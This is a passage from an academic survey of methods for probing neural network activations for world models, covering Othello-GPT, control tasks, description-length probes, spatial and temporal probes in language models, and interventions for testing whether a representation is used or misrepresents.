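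*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares linear probes for both kinds of label with predictors trained on simple summaries of the moves. The summaries recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player had done so and how long ago. They ignored flips, so they described the board as if discs kept their original colours. The best predictor classified 80 per cent of squares correctly with black and white labels and 81 per cent with "mine" and "yours". Linear probes on the released network scored 74.5 and 98.6 per cent respectively. The probe for black and white labels therefore did worse than a method that ignores flips. The probe for relative labels closed 92 per cent of the gap between that method and a perfect score, which it could hardly have done unless the activations contained the effects of flips.

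### What the change of labels measured

In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, the score rose from 75 to more than 99 per cent, although the network, the games and the class of probe stayed the same. In the diagram from the definition of a world model, only M and φ changed, along with the readout g. A question such as "Does Othello-GPT represent the board linearly?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies how to describe the board. Li and colleagues' negative finding was about black and white discs, and Nanda and colleagues rightly say that their results do not contradict it.

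The board is represented as correctly under one description as under the other, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them without loss. Multiplying c = m × t by t gives m = c × t, because t² is always 1. If a reading of a disc is right in one vocabulary, its translation is right in the other. The turn follows from the number of moves unless somebody has passed. An evaluator could translate the answers of the "mine" and "yours" probe and score about 99 per cent on the black and white labels, on which the linear probe had done poorly.

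The score therefore measured how easily a particular kind of probe could extract the information in a particular format. A nonlinear probe, which could multiply, recovered black and white with more than 98 per cent accuracy, which supports this reading. Ease of access also affects how many examples a probe needs. Garg used about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than earlier studies used. With these, a nonlinear probe for black and white reached only 89.2 per cent, while a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 98.6 per cent.

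The encoding format is still a fact about the network, and there is independent evidence that the relative description fits the network better. Attention heads bring together information from earlier moves, and Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. both found heads that attended mainly to one player's moves. In the fourth layer of Hazineh's network, about 87 per cent of the heads' behaviour fell into the "mine" category and 12.5 per cent into "theirs".

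The success of interventions is weaker evidence for preferring the relative labels. Li's method, with black and white labels, left 0.12 errors, and Nanda's, with relative labels, left 0.10. But Nanda's method needed only one vector addition to do about as well as Li's repeated optimisation, which favours the relative labels.

This defence of a single underlying content works only when each description can be translated into the other, as is the case for Othello's colours. Not every pair of descriptions allows this. If we know only which of five broad terrain classes a patch of Mars belongs to, we cannot work out which of the fourteen finer classes it belongs to, so a low score on the finer labels may mean that the network lacks the information.

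### Later work on the same network

More recent studies mostly accept the relative labels and look for further structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) start from the fact that ordinary linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each pairing of the 64 squares with the three labels. These probes don't capture that "mine on C3" and "mine on C4" are related.

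Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B, and it scores each combination as

rᵀ B f.

A high result means the square holds that kind of disc. The probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Squares close together on the board also tended to receive similar vectors. About 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board.

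Accuracy could not have revealed this arrangement. For comparison, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors for the squares and labels, and a tensor product probe scored 99 per cent on these too. But the distance between squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54 per cent of the variation in similarity between the vectors from Othello-GPT, and only 24 per cent with the artificial activations.

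Choosing a probe's form means choosing how to describe the board. Lee and colleagues had to decide in advance to separate squares from labels, and another version that separated rows, columns and labels was also nearly perfect. They do not claim that the network stores the board in either form.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) predicted each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about which squares were mine, yours or empty, which move had just been played and which discs it had flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation.

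The neuron that alternated between colours in Nanda's first observations shows why the vocabulary matters. Its main rule is that C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine, which makes C0 a legal move (Nanda's labels give the row as a letter and the column as a number, counted from zero). In terms of black and white, the same rule needs two versions and a question about whose turn it is, so a tree with only four questions would have less room for anything else.

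Singh and colleagues also switched off neurons whose trees matched a pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern did. The tenfold difference suggests that the trees identify something the network uses, but the move remained fairly probable in most cases, so other neurons must contribute.

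Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe moves instead of boards, distinguishing legal moves from three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate these classes. Cao et al. also tried a detector that needs no training labels and relies on how far the activations shift from one move to the next.

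The evaluators scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher value than a randomly chosen legal move, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored about 0.68, and about 0.75 when a sparse autoencoder first transformed the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned features. To calculate the score, the evaluators still needed the rules of Othello to decide which moves counted as violations.

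Other researchers have varied the network or the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, because most earlier studies had used small ones. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with the same board but different rules or different names for the squares. Linear probes could decode whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every game.

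When the two games differed only in the names of the squares, their probe directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means the same direction. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set of directions to match the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had learned nearly the same arrangement of directions for both vocabularies.

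Another pair of games differed in which trapped discs change colour. Probes trained on one game could alter the board in the other almost as effectively as probes trained on that game. But many sequences of moves are legal in both games and lead to different boards. Until a later move rules out one of the games, the best prediction has to take both boards into account, and an evaluator labelling the activations has to decide which game's board to use.

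## Ruling out scores that come from the data, the task or the probe

A probe may score high for reasons that have little to do with the network. The probe may have learned the property from its own training labels, the input may already have contained the property in readable form, or the network's task may have required it. Each possibility needs a different check.

### What the probe can learn by itself

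Most checks on probes come from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. If the activations at each position identify the word there, a flexible probe can memorise each word's usual label and so score well even if the activations contain no information about grammar.

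Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, and used that label wherever the word occurred. If "walk" happened to draw "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

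They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra tenth of a point is weak evidence about ELMo, since that probe was much better at memorising random labels. With a hidden layer of 10 units, it still scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

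Selectivity can also change which of two layers looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of t₁ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, and repeat. An efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on a label to which the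 probe gives probability p, so the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. With four possible labels, each label in the first block costs 2 bits. A later label costs only 0.15 bits if the probe already gives it a probability of 0.9. The code is therefore short when a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern.

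On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 per cent on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on random ones, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones 515. On the layer below, which has no access to context, accuracy was lower on the real labels than on the random ones, at 93.7 against 96.3 per cent. The real labels still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and Titov got similar results with a second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

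### Whether a network can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Let S be a sentence, R the activations that a network computes from it, and T the grammatical label of a word. Because R depends on nothing but S, its mutual information I with T cannot exceed that of S:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).

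This is the data-processing inequality. No computation on the sentence can add information about the label. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is nearly certain when activations are real numbers, the computation loses no information either, and the two sides are equal. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner's activations cannot contain more information about its position than the camera image does.

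Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure a property of language, not of the network. They argue that evaluators who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a weak probe underestimates the information. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

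The objection is correct about the amount of information, but evaluators usually want to know how accessible the information is. This distinction matters in Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment, which compared BERT, another language model from 2018, with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers whatever the context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's lists do, but the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages and slightly lower in the other six. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and they recommend that researchers find a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Code length is one candidate, because it can differ between two sets of activations that contain the same information.

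Control tasks also have a weakness, because their scores depend partly on the network as well as the probe. Activations that clearly separate one word from another make any list of labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

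Researchers still use these methods. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang in assigning one random label to each word, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on control tasks and selectivity.

Some newer controls test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when the researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among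 states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

### What the input already contains

None of these controls would show whether the property was already readable from the network's input. If an engineer replaced the vacuum cleaner's camera with a receiver that reports coordinates, a linear probe would find the position in the activations, but only because the network had preserved it from the input.

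Li and colleagues exclude such cases with the condition that a world model must be "learned". The evaluator fixes a class of simple functions on the input that corresponds to the class allowed for the readout g. If g must be linear, for example, the functions on the input may be linear too. The model is learned if this class contains no function h such that

h(x) = g(f₁(x)) for every input x,

where f₁ is the part of the network that computes the activations. In other words, no equally simple function gets the same answer directly from the input.

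Inputs can contain more than they seem to, as a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows. Suppose that n numbers describe the state of a system, that a smooth rule F takes each state to the next, and that an observer records a single number α at each step:

α(x), α(F(x)), α(F(F(x))), …

A single observation leaves out most of the state. But under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive observations determines the state, and the windows form a smoothly deformed copy of the original state space. For a swinging pendulum, n is 2 because the state consists of an angle and a speed, so by the theorem, five readings of the angle are enough. In this case, two closely spaced readings are nearly enough, because their difference gives the approximate speed.

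By Li and colleagues' condition, a network trained to predict the next angle has not learned speed, because speed is close to a weighted sum of two of its inputs. The network might still appear to have discovered speed, since it never received that quantity directly. For other systems, the deformed copy may be so distorted that no weighted sum of observations recovers the original variables. A network that undoes this distortion has done some computation, even though it has added no information.

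### Places, dates and word statistics

In the best-known disputed case, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama-2 language models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and each person's year of death, from the activations at the end of the name. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The largest model reached 0.911 for places and 0.835 for years of death. A nonlinear probe raised these only to 0.926 and 0.839. For places within New York City, the linear probe scored only 0.359.

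Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the possibility that the model records only which country a place is in. Let cₖ be 1 if a place is in country k and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then compute

latitude ≈ Σₖ (average latitude of country k) × cₖ,

which puts every place at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe's training labels, and the model would contain only a list of countries.

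Gurnee and Tegmark tested how well their probe generalises by leaving whole countries out of its training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong location. They considered this weak evidence that the model contains spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

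Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same probes on static word vectors, which are based on the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people that share a name. The table compares the results for names that have an article vector.

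| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match the language model Pythia on R² for places, but their typical error is twice as large. The comparison also favors the article vectors, because each is already matched to the correct place or person, while a language model has to infer the identity from the name.

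Most of the language models' advantage comes from sorting places by country and people by century. A predictor given only each place's country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude, and one given only each person's century reaches 1.00 for year of death. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for the GloVe averages.

That comparison probably understates what Llama-2 contains, because a probe trained on the whole world gains most by getting the country right. Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that country membership could linearly predict, and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its correlation with latitude within countries was 0.55, and 0.46 when Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict. Llama-2 therefore contains some geographic information finer than country membership, including some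 that the static vectors can't predict. For years of death within a century, the same procedure left almost nothing (0.03).

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geography in language models, trained control probes on randomly permuted targets. Permuting coordinates breaks the link between names and places for every kind of vector, so this control measures what the probe can memorise but would not have revealed the overlap with simple word statistics. Barenholtz recommends that researchers always report the score of static vectors on the same items.

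A mathematical result explains why word statistics contain maps at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two words occur together, beyond what chance would produce, depends only on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j).

Standard word vectors then vary as waves across places or dates. For the twelve months, the two main components of month number i are proportional to cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), so the months form a circle. For places and years, long waves dominate, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates the coordinate. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in large language models. The months still formed a circle after they removed all the statistics on months occurring together, because words such as "ski"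 also carry information about the season.

The result undercuts the inference from a good map to a sophisticated model of the Earth, but it does not make the map inaccurate. Writers tend to mention neighbouring places together, so the positions of real places shape the text and, through it, the vectors.

Li and colleagues say Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs more work before anyone can call the model learned, but their formal condition doesn't fit this case well. The condition concerns the network's input, while the word statistics are in the training text and not in a name like "Paris". Suppose each name enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which name it is. A weighted sum of that list can assign any coordinates to any name, so a suitable h always exists and, under their condition, no property of a name could count as learned. But such an h would be useless for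 a new name, which is why Barenholtz's comparison with a simpler method trained on text is more informative.

### What the output requires

A network may also contain a property simply because its task is to report that property. If researchers train a network to judge whether a review is favourable, finding the judgement in a late layer is no surprise. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no function h from a class of simple functions on the output satisfies

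h(f₂(z)) = g(z) for the activations z,

where f₂ is the rest of the network. This use of the word has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly during training.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner returns to its charging station by turning directly towards it. The motor command then gives the station's direction, so a representation of that direction is not emergent. A representation of the vacuum cleaner's position on the floor plan could still be emergent, because it may make the same turn from many places.

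The formal condition is narrower than the idea behind it, because a task can require a property that its output does not show. For example, predicting legal Othello moves more or less requires knowing the board, but a list of legal moves does not show who owns each disc. A representation of the board can therefore count as emergent even though the network could hardly predict legal moves without it.

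### What makes a readout simple

All these checks rely on a class of "simple" functions, and what counts as simple depends on the coordinates. Suppose two activations store the robot's distances east and north of a corner, x and y. A linear probe can read the position on the floor plan. Now rewrite the same two numbers as the robot's distance r from the corner and its angle θ from east:

x = r cos θ, y = r sin θ.

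The polar coordinates r and θ keep all the information about a point's position, but no weighted sum of them gives x. More generally, if an invertible function T rewrites the activations z as z′ = T(z), the readout g(z) becomes g(T⁻¹(z′)), which may be nonlinear even when g is linear. If any invertible T were allowed, an evaluator could make almost any property that the activations determine look simple. The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928, arguing that a claim about structure is nearly empty unless something limits which relations count.

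Description length still depends on the probe, because Alice and Bob have to agree beforehand on the probe's form and how to train it. Voita and Titov's code lengths gave stable results across ten probe settings, but all the probes were small neural networks of the same general type.

The best defence of linear probes is that they test for properties the network's next layer can use immediately. A unit in that layer typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, so it can respond directly to a property that is itself such a sum. Pimentel and colleagues otherwise favour complex probes, but they accept that simple ones may show whether later parts of a system can easily use the information.

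This argument also determines which changes of coordinates are harmless. If W contains the next layer's weights and A is any invertible matrix, then

Wz = (WA⁻¹)(Az).

The network can therefore store Az in place of z, adjust its weights and compute the same output, and every linear readout stays linear. After a nonlinear change, such as from x and y to r and θ, the next layer would generally have to undo the change before it could compute the same result. The network's architecture, rather than the evaluator's taste, thus gives linear functions a special status.

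The defence is limited because two layers together can compute nonlinear functions, so the network may still be able to use information that a linear probe misses. It also does not support the stricter rule that a property must appear in a single neuron, because the matrix A can spread one neuron's value over many.

It also doesn't help with the modelling function φ, which maps the living room to a point on the floor plan. No later layer takes the living room as input, so the network's construction doesn't indicate which functions of the room are simple. A linear probe can show that the network stores x and y rather than r and θ, but only if the evaluator thinks to test both pairs.

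## Testing use and telling whose error a wrong reading is

A linear probe can show that a network stores the robot's position in a format the next layer could use, but not that the next layer uses it. Li and colleagues illustrate this by splitting the activations Z into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains the world model, but f₂, the rest of the network, depends only on Z₂. A probe trained on all of Z finds the model in Z₁ and scores well, even though erasing Z₁ would not change the network's output. They think this could easily happen in practice, because when a network has many activations, some weighted sum of them will probably match some simple feature of the world, whether or not the network uses it.

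### Causal and causally complete models

Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" if the state read from the activations is enough to determine the output. Formally, there must be a function φ₂ from the model M to the outputs Y such that

f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) for the activations z.

For the vacuum cleaner, this would mean that its position on the floor plan determines every motor command. An engineer could then describe the network as a function of position instead of camera images, and predict what any change to the activations would do. Li and colleagues think complete models may exist in networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face, but they do not expect to find one in ChatGPT.

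Their weaker condition, "causal", concerns only one aspect of the output. The evaluator chooses a simplified description A of the outputs, such as whether the robot turns left or right, and a function h that maps each output to A. The model is causal if

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

and if this aspect of the output varies at all.

Testing either equation requires more than observing the network on ordinary inputs. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ each contain a copy of the robot's position, and f₂ still ignores Z₁. The two copies agree for every image the camera can produce, so the position read from Z₁ predicts the motor commands perfectly. The equations fail only when the copies differ, which no image can cause. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the causal equation on activations that no input produces. An intervention that changes Z₁ alone creates such activations, and in this example it would leave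 the motor commands unchanged.

Their main example is Radford and colleagues' review network, in which one neuron's value followed the sentiment of the text. This alone shows only a correlation. Radford and colleagues then held the neuron at a fixed value while the network generated text. According to Li and colleagues, human labellers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. In the equation, g(z) is the neuron's value, h is the labellers' judgement of the generated text, and φ₂ maps zero to "negative" and one to "positive".

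This model is causal but not complete, because the sentiment of a review rarely determines its next character. Li and colleagues also mention a 2019 paper by Donnelly and Roegiest that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues consider its results unclear. The experiment also relies on a description of both input and output, since people judged the sentiment of the reviews the network read and of the text it wrote. If they had classified the generated text by length or topic, the same intervention might have had no visible effect.

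### Harding's tests for use and misrepresentation

An intervention that changes the output can still mislead. In an example from Harding, the language model BERT correctly rates "waves" above "wave" for the gap in "The man with the children … at us". Researchers suspect that it uses information about whether each noun is singular or plural. They alter the activations until a probe can no longer detect this information, and BERT then rates the two verbs about equally. But if the same alteration also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, the result would be poor evidence that BERT uses number.

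Of Harding's three criteria, information is the easiest to establish, since a successful probe is enough. Harding tests use with an "ablate" intervention, which must reduce the information about one property and leave everything else alone. If z is the original activations and z′ the altered ones, every plausible probe g for the property must become less certain:

H(g(z′)) > H(g(z)).

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities that the probe assigns to the labels. It is 0.08 bits when the probe gives "singular" 99 per cent and "plural" 1 per cent, and 1 bit when it gives each 50 per cent. Probes for all other properties must give nearly the same answers as before.

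A network uses a property if ablating that property makes its output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If ablating grammatical number changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was using number. If the model instead switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", its performance may also drop, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

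A "correct" intervention tests for misrepresentation by moving the predictions of all plausible probes towards the true label, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the output improves in an expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property. In Harding's example of the rejected sentence about waltzes, researchers would shift the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, misrepresentation explains the mistake. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech in any sentence, BERT would be failing to represent the word's part of speech rather than misrepresenting it.

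A common shortcut is to copy activations from another input that has the desired property. Harding points out that this doesn't test for misrepresentation unless the researchers already know the copied activations are correct. The copying shows how the network would behave if it had processed a different sentence, which may not be how it would behave if it had processed the original sentence correctly.

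Real experiments can only approximate these definitions, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding suggests training several probes, checking the properties named in rival explanations, and comparing the results with those of random changes of the same size. One method repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the directions it uses, until linear probes can no longer recover the property. A nonlinear probe can still recover it, so later layers may be able to as well. Some properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

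### Whether misrepresentation belongs among the criteria

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to make two objections to these criteria. One is to Harding's decision to define representation relative to a single task. Having the map explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. If we say only that a system represents the streets for one route, we lose that wider explanation. Yetman instead requires that the information support robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt.

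Yetman's account better captures what we usually mean by having a map. But it also makes a claim about representation harder to establish, since an experiment on one task supports only a narrower claim about that task. Yetman accepts that tying representation to a task is not a serious fault given Harding's aim of testing particular language applications.

The other objection is that misrepresentation should not be a criterion. Harding includes it because representation is supposed to explain success and misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Whether a map helps depends on how someone uses it as well as on its accuracy.

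These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but not that representation can do without a standard of correctness. Yetman presupposes such a standard in calling the highway map inaccurate even though the driver arrives. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a more modest role for Harding's third criterion, as a condition that any adequate theory of content must meet rather than something that helps determine what a state represents. On that reading, researchers can follow Yetman in identifying representations without first finding an error, but they still need an account of error before they can call a representation accurate.

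### Four causes of a wrong reading

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has to turn into a doorway 300 cm east of the west wall. The engineer's label puts the robot 140 cm from the wall, but the probe's reading is 190 cm. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The network is mistaken. Glare on the camera has produced the activations that normally occur at 190 cm, and the robot steers accordingly.
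- The probe is poor. The activations contain the right position and the robot uses it, but the probe extracts it badly in this part of the room.
- The label is wrong. The robot is 190 cm from the wall, and the engineer made a slip.
- The network tracks a different variable. The activations contain the robot's distance from its charging station, which it uses only to return there. The station stood 100 cm from the wall while the engineer trained the probe, so the probe learned to add 100. Somebody has since moved the station 50 cm closer to the wall. The robot is now 90 cm from it, and the probe adds 100 to get 190.

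The score is the same in all four cases because the reading differs from the label by 50 cm in each. The engineer can tell the cases apart by measuring the robot's position again with a different instrument, watching how far the robot drives before turning, training a better probe on the same activations, and moving the station another 20 cm towards the wall. The engineer can also carry out a "correct" intervention, changing the activations until good probes read 140.

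| Cause | New measurement | Distance driven before turning | Better probe | Better probe after the station moves | Distance driven after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network mistaken | 140 cm | 110 cm, too short | 190 cm | 190 cm | 160 cm, right |
| Probe poor | 140 cm | 160 cm, right | 140 cm | 140 cm | Nothing to correct |
| Label wrong | 190 cm | 110 cm, right | 190 cm | 190 cm | 160 cm, too far |
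| Different variable | 140 cm | 160 cm, right | 190 cm | 210 cm | 160 cm, no change |

The intervention improves the robot's driving only if the network was mistaken. If the label was wrong, the intervention makes the robot fail a drive that would have succeeded. The robot's performance can therefore be evidence against a label, provided the engineer judges performance independently, for example by whether the robot gets through the doorway.

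The behaviour matters because a better probe might learn to undo the glare's effect, as it could with the lens that swaps left and right. Baker and colleagues call a related case "misuse", where the right information is present in a usable format but leads to the wrong action.

The station experiment works only because the engineer thought to test the station. If the activations had tracked distance from a lamp or the brightness of the floor, moving the station would have changed nothing, and the engineer might have wrongly concluded that the network was tracking its position. No list of alternative variables is complete, so this explanation is the hardest of the four to rule out.

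*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* reports a case in which the labels were in doubt. The researchers audited AeroIntent, a benchmark for recognising a drone's intent from short videos, and asked whether networks represent how fast the drone approaches or recedes. They had two sources of labels, a reconstruction from colour and depth images and the simulator's own record. On 7 of 20 drone programs, one source labelled the drone as approaching and the other as receding. Across 154 sequences, the correlation between the two sources was only 0.350.

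The paper concludes that the reconstruction is a different variable from the simulator's record, not just a noisy version of it. Random noise in labels should weaken a probe's correlation with them, but the readout's correlation was −0.269 with the reconstruction and only −0.064 with the simulator's record. This is weak support because the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test (p = 0.636). The disagreements in sign are a better reason to distrust the reconstruction.

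The audit also shows why failing to find a property is hard to interpret. With all features combined, the highest positive correlation between a readout and the drone's speed was 0.080. The activations may lack the information, the readout may have been too weak, or there may have been too little data, since the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more.

### Why accuracy needs a standard for error

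Sometimes the evidence supports two explanations. Suppose the robot also uses its distance from the charging station to find the doorway, and it turns 50 cm too early after somebody moves the station. The reading changes whenever the station moves, which suggests that the network tracks a different variable. But correcting the reading to 140 also corrects the robot's path, which suggests that the network misrepresents the robot's position. The engineer could know every activation and every effect of changing it, and still not know whether the network misrepresents the distance to the wall or correctly represents the distance to the station.

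Correlation can't settle whose error a wrong reading is. Baker and colleagues discuss a brain area that responds to faces, and suppose for the sake of argument that it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, this response represents "a face or a face-like outlet" and is correct in both cases. Widening what the state represents in this way could remove any apparent error. Every representation would then be accurate, so accuracy couldn't distinguish good representations from bad ones.

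Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representations. At the level of information, a state represents anything it carries information about, so there is no basis for calling it wrong. At the level of usability, researchers add an assumption about the system's goals or about what later stages can decode. If the goal is to identify other people, responding to an electrical outlet as if it were a face is a mistake. At the level of actual use, researchers trace a particular failure to the state that caused it. For example, when a robot hand closes on empty space, some internal state has probably had the effect that a real object would normally have. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research.

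Even knowing how a system uses a state may not reveal what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the frog to catch prey. But according to Baker and colleagues, researchers still debate whether this activity represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". If it represents food, a frog that snaps at a moving piece of cardboard is in error. But if it represents small moving objects, the representation is accurate and the frog is just unlucky.

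There are three main candidates for the standard that an evaluator could use: the evaluator's own label, the system's task, and the function that training gave to the activations. (Some accounts appeal instead to shared structure, like that between a map and a city.)

The evaluator's label is the easiest standard to apply because every case can be scored against it. By this standard, the robot that steers by its charging station is wrong about its distance from the wall. The label depends entirely on the choice of M and φ, and a network can be marked wrong about a variable it doesn't use.

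The system's task gives a standard that depends less on the evaluator's interest in walls. Harding's "correct" intervention uses the label to decide which way to change the activations and the task to judge the result. Suppose that on one occasion the activations put both the robot and the doorway 50 cm too far east. The robot would still drive the right distance, and correcting only the robot's position in the activations would make it overshoot. By Harding's test, the activations do not misrepresent the robot's position, even though they don't match the label. That verdict is reasonable because moving everything by the same amount is equivalent to measuring from a different corner of the room.

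An evaluator can detect failure at a task without labelling any states, for example by counting missed doorways. But "missed doorway" is a description of the outcome. To say that the robot missed the doorway because it was wrong about its position, the evaluator also needs a description that includes position. The evaluator can also describe the task in different ways. Baker and colleagues point out that the texture of a maze's walls doesn't matter to a rat whose task is to get through the maze, but may matter if its task is to find food and it could climb out.

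The remaining candidate comes from teleological theories of content. As Chalmers explains, on these theories what a state represents depends on what it correlated with in the environment where the system evolved or, possibly, learned. If the activations followed the robot's position throughout training, they still represent its position when glare disrupts them, so they are wrong at that point. This standard does not depend on what an evaluator later decides to label. Some versions of the theory would not call this misrepresentation, however, since Harding notes that they usually don't count an error as misrepresentation when the system works normally and the error comes only from the environment.

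Training history often leaves more than one answer open. If the station never moved during training, the activations correlated equally well with distance from the station and distance from the wall, so their history gives no reason to prefer either. Harding adds that modern language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and it is not obvious which stage determines the function. The review network was trained to predict the next character, not to detect sentiment. A teleological account could say that the neuron's function was to track the writer's feelings or to track a pattern of favourable words, but someone has to describe both before choosing between them.

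## Testing how the network generalises

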